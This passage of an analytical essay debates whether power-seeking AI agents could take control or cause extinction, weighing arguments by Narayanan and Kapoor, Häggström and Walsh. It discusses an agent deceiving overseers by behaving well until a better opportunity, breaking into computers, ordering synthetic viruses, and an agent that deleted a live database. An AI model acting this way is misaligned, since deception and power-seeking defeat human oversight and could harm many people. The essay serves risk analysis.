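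People who seize power depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey, and they grow old and die. An agent could instead rely on copies of itself, which might share its goal and so cooperate without bribes or threats. But the agent would still depend on people to maintain its electricity supply, chips and buildings, at least until robots could do that work. Its copies might also have conflicting goals, if each wanted to keep a different firm's bill low.

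Human-level common sense cannot rule out power-seeking agents, since it hasn't ruled out power-seeking people. Humanity has survived its tyrants partly because none of them controlled the whole world. The point about intent does not show, however, that current training produces such agents.

### Whether society would stop such an agent

Narayanan and Kapoor give a good reason to expect that people would stop a system without common sense long before it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe by taking an order too literally. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organizations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. A system without common sense would fail at the less important work. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it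 down and redesign it rather than put it in charge of a factory.

The argument has much in its favour. Each early failure costs somebody money, so firms have a reason to find it even if they aren't especially worried about extinction. Replit restricted its agent's access to live databases within days of one well-publicized deletion. Insurers and courts add pressure, and regulators in aviation and medicine already require evidence of safety before anyone can use a new product.

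Testing works less well for rare faults. A system that goes badly wrong once in 10,000 jobs has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a 1,000-job trial without revealing the fault (0.9999^1000). Its owners might then use it for millions of jobs, or for one job where failure would be a catastrophe.

Organizations in a hurry also give machines important roles too early. The satellite system that alarmed Petrov had gone into service the year before. Chatham House reports that the Soviet Union had rushed it into use and that 12 of its satellites had already failed. The country still relied on it to warn of a nuclear attack. But the story also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because Petrov had learned from those failures to distrust the system, and his superiors had never given it the power to launch missiles.

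A more basic difficulty is that gradual promotion keeps any agent that behaves well in minor roles, whether it has good aims or is shrewdly waiting for a better opportunity. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system might deceive people in this way, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers have to work on before and after release, not as a reason to expect disaster. Whether their confidence is justified depends on how well people can detect deception, and an agent with more common sense would be harder to catch.

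Häggström questions whether an AI would need human-like common sense to be dangerous. He thinks it more useful to ask which abilities an AI would need to take power from people. He suggests that designing better AI is probably one, and that language may be another, because people exert much of their control over the world by speaking and writing. A system could be superhuman at these and still make mistakes that no child would. His example of this combination on a small scale is the program that mastered Sokoban without learning that boxes get stuck in corners. He says nobody has given a clear argument that it couldn't also happen on a large scale.

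Narayanan and Kapoor's account of gradual promotion might be such an argument, at least for systems that depend on people to give them responsibility, but a system that broke into computers would not have to wait for promotion. Sokoban is weak evidence about taking power, because the puzzle has fixed rules and the program can see the whole board. Anyone who tries to take over a country has to deal with suspicious officials, broken equipment and rumours, and common sense helps with all of these. Häggström's argument therefore shows that we can't infer from an AI's silly mistakes that it is safe, but it doesn't show that an AI without common sense is likely to succeed in taking power.

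Others argue that even a very intelligent agent would meet too much resistance to cause an existential catastrophe. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says the story of an AI turning the planet into paperclips confuses intelligence with power. He argues that the AI would need planning permission for its factories, interest groups would take it to court, and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers, much as people now oppose new data centres.

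This seems right about any plan that requires building thousands of factories in public. Walsh's next example shows how an agent might avoid such resistance. Researchers at Stanford used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, sent the genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory, and received the viruses in test tubes. The experiment cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most. An agent that could place such an order would face no protesters, but the laboratory could refuse the order, and the agent would still need a way to release the viruses.

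The most general reason for optimism is that any single agent would face other agents, as well as the courts, newspapers and armies that an ambitious politician faces. Powerful parties with conflicting aims usually find some arrangement short of destroying each other. Criminal gangs divide territory, companies look for new customers instead of ruining their rivals, and people mostly avoid jellyfish rather than try to exterminate them. Agents from different developers would have different goals, and many would have reasons to expose one that threatened them all.

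One version of this argument adds that greater ability should not make conquest more likely, because it makes cooperation easier too. That holds only if both become easier to a similar degree. Suppose that sharing the electricity supply with people takes 10 units of an agent's resources a year, and fighting for all of it would take 100. If greater ability halves both amounts, the agent still shares. If it reduces the amount for fighting to 4 and the amount for sharing only to 5, the agent fights. Indifference can also do great harm, since people have driven many rainforest species to extinction without having anything against them.

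The more agents differ, the better they would be at checking one another. Developers use similar methods and much of the same public text, so agents from two companies may share some blind spots, though probably fewer than two copies of one model. A hospital that has one company's agent write prescriptions and another's check them would get some protection. But it should not expect the 0.1 percent that independent checkers would achieve, so it would be wise to keep its pharmacists.
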